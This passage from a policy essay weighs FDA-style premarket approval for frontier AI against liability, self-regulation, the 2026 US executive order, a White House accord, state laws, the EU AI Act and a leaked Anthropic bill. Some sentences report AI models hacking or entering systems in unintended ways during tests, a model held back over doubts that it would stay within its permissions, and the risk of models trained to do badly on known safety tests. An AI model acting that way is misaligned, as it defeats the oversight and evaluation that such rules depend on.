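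The courts have not provided dependable protection either. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a federal judge in California called the decision "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Four weeks later a federal appeals court upheld the designation, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judges may defer even more to a safety regulator. Vincent Kleinfeld, a lawyer who worked on drug approvals, wrote in 1970 that not one judge in a hundred would rule against the FDA once it had warned of danger.

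Much would therefore depend on the wording of the law. Congress could limit the agency to a short list of named dangers. It could also set a deadline after which a model is approved unless the agency has objected, as the 1938 drug law did for new drugs. The list would be hard to write while experts disagree about how to measure the dangers, and the deadline would let models through whenever the agency had too few staff to review them in time.

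### Small developers

Requiring approval could also protect the largest AI companies from competition. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argues that compliance before release is expensive, which favours established companies such as Anthropic. Drug regulation offers some evidence for this. Henninger reports that the economist Sam Peltzman found the 1962 drug law made it harder to introduce drugs that competed with existing ones. The average number of effective new drugs also fell from 43 a year in the decade before the law to 16 in the decade after, though a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the law caused the whole drop.

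A threshold could exempt small developers. GPT-4 may have cost $100 million to train, according to a figure Lemieux cites, and a company that can raise that much can probably afford a safety review. But the right threshold would be hard to maintain. As training becomes cheaper, models below the threshold will gain abilities that only the largest models used to have, and lowering it to include them would also include the small companies it was meant to exempt.

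### Models anyone can download

When asked at the Frontiers Forum about AI built in basements, Harari replied that powerful systems cost too much for individuals to make. That is still true of training the most capable models. But people can download and run open-weight models without training them, on rented computers if necessary. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and only some months behind the leading American models.

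Castro concludes that approval would burden American companies without stopping determined criminals from getting similar abilities. He gives no figures, but the basic point is sound. An American agency could stop an American company from publishing a model's weights and bar businesses from selling services that run on unapproved foreign models, but it could not stop someone from downloading such a model.

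A refusal would therefore delay the danger, by six months if a foreign open-weight model took that long to catch up with the refused American one. For a model that is good at finding software flaws, six months might be long enough to repair many of them. The delay would help much less with the harms Harari feared, because a propaganda bot doesn't need the latest model.

### Foreign rivals

In the same talk, Harari anticipated the objection that slower deployment would make democracies fall behind dictatorships, and said the truth was "exactly the opposite". He argued that unregulated AI would cause chaos in public debate, which dictatorships could contain more easily because they run on orders, while democracies depend on conversation. If a democracy waited too long to regulate AI, it would no longer be able to hold the public conversation needed to do so democratically.

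Harari offered little evidence for any of this, and no study appears to have tested the argument as a whole. The step about dictatorships has the most support. As the James Madison Institute notes, China's government already decides which AI products its citizens can use and what content those products may produce. The claim that AI will ruin democratic debate is much less certain, and Harari again relied on the weak precedent of social media to support it. The final step is speculation, and democracies often pass laws during bitter disputes.

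The argument also overlooks that a dictatorship can aim its own bots at another country's voters, whatever that country allows its own companies to release. Many people who worry about falling behind are thinking of economic and military power, not public debate. Harari's better answer to them is that his ban would let research continue, though it would still cost the companies revenue that could pay for research. However, foreign companies would need the same approval to sell to American customers, as foreign drug companies do.

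### Alternatives to approval

One alternative is liability, which lets companies release what they like but makes them pay for the harm. Officials don't have to predict anything. However, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it is hard to separate a fault in a model from a mistake by the business using it, and that insurers have little history to use in pricing the risks. According to the legal publication Just Security, the industry tells lawmakers that existing law is adequate, then argues in court that it doesn't cover AI.

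Unlike approval, liability does not stop a dangerous product before release. No company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and damage to public debate has no obvious victim who could sue. Liability can also make companies too cautious. About 33 million women took Bendectin, an approved drug for morning sickness, and its maker never lost a case over it. The company still withdrew the drug when it faced about 700 more claims, Henninger writes.

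Lorica would rather apply existing laws to particular uses of AI. The FDA already does this in medicine, and had approved more than 800 AI-enabled devices by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe*. Unlike a general-purpose model, a device for reading scans has a stated purpose and measurable errors. But rules for particular uses don't control the model itself, and they depend on people seeking approval, which someone who wants help with a biological weapon will not do.

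Hassabis proposes that the industry regulate itself under government supervision. The new body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokers fund and a federal agency supervises. It would test frontier models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. It might also recruit experts, who mostly work in the private sector, more easily than a government agency could.

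The main drawback is a loss of independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky investments received top grades. The Council on Foreign Relations article therefore recommends that industry not fund the work of defining what counts as safe. Under Hassabis's plan, participation would also be voluntary at first, so a company could avoid an unfavorable result by staying out. Later, participation would become a condition of deployment in the United States. The body would then control release much as the FDA does for drugs, and most of the objections to approval would apply to it too.

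## Who else has used the comparison, and what the law now requires

Six years before Harari's essay, Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) made a detailed legal case for a software regulator modeled on the FDA. Tutt, a US Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed banning the sale or distribution of certain complex and dangerous algorithms until a federal agency had approved them. While Harari asked only for safety checks, Tutt would have required the maker to show that the algorithm was safe for its intended use, that it worked, and that there were adequate measures to prevent harmful misuse.

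Tutt wanted to leave most software alone. The agency would sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they were, from programs that follow fixed instructions to systems that can improve themselves, and would scrutinise only the most opaque and dangerous. It could also set standards or require disclosure. Tutt counted premarket approval among the most aggressive powers it might have.

Tutt also suggested what a test could look like, which Harari never did. A self-driving car would have to show, with 95% confidence, that it would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American roads in 2012. To prove this, by the same arithmetic as for a drug trial in which nobody is harmed, the car would have to drive about 265 million miles without a fatal accident. The test is demanding, but it has a clear pass mark. Tutt's other examples were algorithms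 for trading shares and screening job applicants. Each of these systems does one job and has failures that someone can count, so his scheme suits the AI of 2017 better than the general-purpose models that alarmed Harari.

Tutt's main argument for acting early came from the FDA's history. Congress expanded the agency's powers after people had been poisoned or injured, and he wanted an algorithm agency to exist before the first disaster. He told those who thought it was too soon that it could become too late "in the blink of an eye".

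The comparison soon spread beyond law journals. In 2018 the mathematician Hannah Fry told Segal, in *We Need an FDA For Algorithms*, that companies using data and algorithms were like the old sellers of patent medicines, who could bottle any coloured liquid and make a fortune. In 2019 Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and the AI researcher Stuart Russell came closer to Harari's concern when they called for trials to protect people's "cognitive autonomy" and the political health of society. In their article *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials*, which appears on the website of the Information Professionals Association, they complained that companies test whether software runs as expected but not what it does to users, which is like checking a drug for contaminants and ignoring its active ingredients.

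At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before companies deploy AI widely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a new agency to license the most capable systems. They spoke less than three weeks after Harari's Economist essay, but the idea had been around for years and there is no sign that either took it from him. In *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised policymakers for considering premarket approval.

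### From Claude Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software. Although no law required it to restrict the model, Anthropic gave access only to a handful of partner companies because it feared that attackers would use such a model before defenders could repair their systems.

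The White House then took up the comparison. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said in a television interview that the administration was studying a possible executive order under which future models that might create vulnerabilities would be released only once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported. Taken literally, this was the proposal Harari made in the Economist, but limited to one kind of danger.

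The government had little capacity to carry it out. Its main testing body was the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* reports that CAISI had completed 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had voluntary testing agreements with five leading developers. But it had only about 30 staff and had received $30 million since 2024. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, called it "chronically underfunded" and recommended giving it $50–100 million a year.

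Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called off the event because he disliked the text. According to PBS, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. The rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. On 2 June he signed a revised order that allowed up to 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

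The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is not much like drug approval. It requires officials to develop a classified test of how good models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps select.

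The 30 days therefore run before release to the partners, and the order sets no waiting period before public release. It also sets no safety standard that a model must meet. The classified test determines whether a model is covered, but the order doesn't require anyone to decide whether a covered model is safe. If the FDA worked this way, it would establish that a product was a powerful drug and leave the rest to the manufacturer.

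The order makes more sense as a way to give defenders a head start. It also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs, and helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to defensive tools. If a model can find thousands of flaws, a month in which only defenders have it could be very useful. But the month does not make the model safer, whereas a drug trial is supposed to reveal whether the drug is too dangerous to sell.

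Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, argues that the order is voluntary in form but sets up a substantial process for reviewing models before release. That is a fair point, since a later government could make the same process compulsory. The order itself gives no authority to do so, and its section on frontier models states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

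In that clause the administration disclaimed any power to approve models, but it kept its powers under other laws. The same month, the Commerce Department issued the export-control order that Londoño criticised, which told Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its models.

Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they roughly met the deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it. Some secrecy about the test is reasonable, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. The case for keeping the procedure secret seems weaker. The FDA keeps many trade secrets confidential, but anyone can look up what a drug company must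 submit and how long the review should take.

### Hinton's version

On 6 October, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, used the podcast Smart Girl Dumb Questions to call for what *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) describes as an approval system for AI. He argued that a company cannot sell a new drug until it convinces the FDA, which takes a great deal of work and costs about a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least as much. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported these remarks in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), adding that OpenAI had recently held back its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions.

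Hinton had just attended a private briefing for US senators, where he heard the idea that AI companies should have to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. It made him slightly more optimistic about politics, though he recognised that the senators who came were already worried about AI. He did not want to stop AI development and thought nobody could, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a longer Chinese account of the interview.

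He was clearer than Harari about the burden of proof, and he put the cost of meeting it at a billion dollars. That is more than thirty times what CAISI had received in two years, so a regulator with CAISI's budget would struggle to check the resulting evidence. The companies could afford it, but they would still have to work out which tests to run.

Harari guessed that the situation could become much worse within a year or two, though he stressed that this was speculation. If he is right, Congress would have to create an agency, staff it and agree on its tests in less time than it has usually taken to pass any AI law. This is a good reason to start with the existing testing bodies, and perhaps with a narrow list of dangers.

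Hinton and Harari both co-authored the 2024 paper in *Science*, so their views are not wholly independent. But Hinton's and Hassett's proposals show that people with very different politics and fears find the comparison natural. They do not show that Harari persuaded any of them.

### What companies must do now

A week before Hinton's interview, the administration had chosen a different approach. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, each company should have four layers of control:

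- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord covers training, so it addresses some dangers that Harari's proposed ban on release would miss. It mentions models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways, as models from three of the signatories had done during tests. But it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei said it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

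The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a board review by then, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

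Each company also chooses its own auditor. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, warns in *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* that even a government agency could encourage "check-box certification" and fall under the industry's influence. Those risks are greater when the company picks the auditor and helps write the standards.

State laws are narrower but enforceable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. Each developer decides how to test and what result would be unacceptable, and it can change its framework later if it publishes its reasons.

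New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Even with the ban, the law would not have required premarket approval, because developers would have judged the risk themselves and the state would have had to challenge them afterwards.

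Illinois will require more checking. Its SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. The audit examines the company's practices, though, and a company may release and retire several models between audits.

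The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring tests of the models themselves. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations, impose fines and, if necessary, have a model restricted or withdrawn, but developers do not need its permission to release one.

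The table compares these rules with American drug law.

| Rule | Is testing required? | Who does it? | Must anyone approve release? | Who bears the burden of proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | Yes | The company, under FDA rules | Yes, the FDA | The company |
| Executive order, June 2026 | No, voluntary | Government, for cyber abilities | No | Nobody, as there is no verdict on safety |
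| White House Accord | Promised, not required by law | The company and its auditor | No | The company, but only to its auditor and board |
| California SB 53 | As the company's own framework provides | The company | No | The state, to prove a violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As the company's own framework provides | The company | No | The state, to prove a violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | As the framework provides, with yearly audits from 2028 | The company, then an independent auditor | No | The company must satisfy an auditor; the state must prove a violation |
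| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | The company; the Commission may also test | No, but the Commission can order withdrawal | The company must show compliance; the Commission must justify withdrawal |

None of the AI rules requires approval before release. The states have mostly copied the drug system's post-market surveillance, by making companies report incidents within 72 hours or 15 days. This is useful for harms that show up as incidents, but a slow loss of trust in public debate, Harari's main concern, would probably never trigger a report.

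Harari's other proposal, that AIs disclose that they are AIs, has done better. Since August 2026 the EU AI Act has generally required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. He can't take credit for the rule, which was already in the Commission's first draft in April 2021. It became law while approval of frontier models did not, probably because it is cheap to follow and doesn't require anyone to measure danger.

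### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

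The draft reverses drug law's burden of proof by requiring the government to prove that a catastrophe is imminent, rather than requiring the company to prove that its product is safe. If tests of a new model were inconclusive and experts saw a 5% chance that it would cause a catastrophe within three years, the company could not prove the model safe. The government would probably fail to meet its burden too, because a 5% chance is far from proof and three years is hardly imminent.

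The word "imminent" makes the test especially hard to meet. An inconclusive review like METR's would be enough for a cautious regulator to ask for more tests, but it would fall far short of what a judge would need to block a release under the draft. By the time the government could prove that a catastrophe was imminent, it might have little time left to prevent it.

After its disputes with the Commerce Department and the Pentagon, Anthropic has understandable reasons to want a judge involved. A high standard of proof would make it harder for an administration to punish a company by inventing a safety concern. It would also protect Anthropic's revenue.

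But courts can review refusals without imposing this burden of proof. When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, the manufacturer can challenge the refusal in court. The judges ask whether the agency followed the law and had adequate evidence for its decision, and the agency does not have to prove that the drug would cause a disaster. Congress could give AI companies the same protection against arbitrary refusals and still require them to show that their models are safe.
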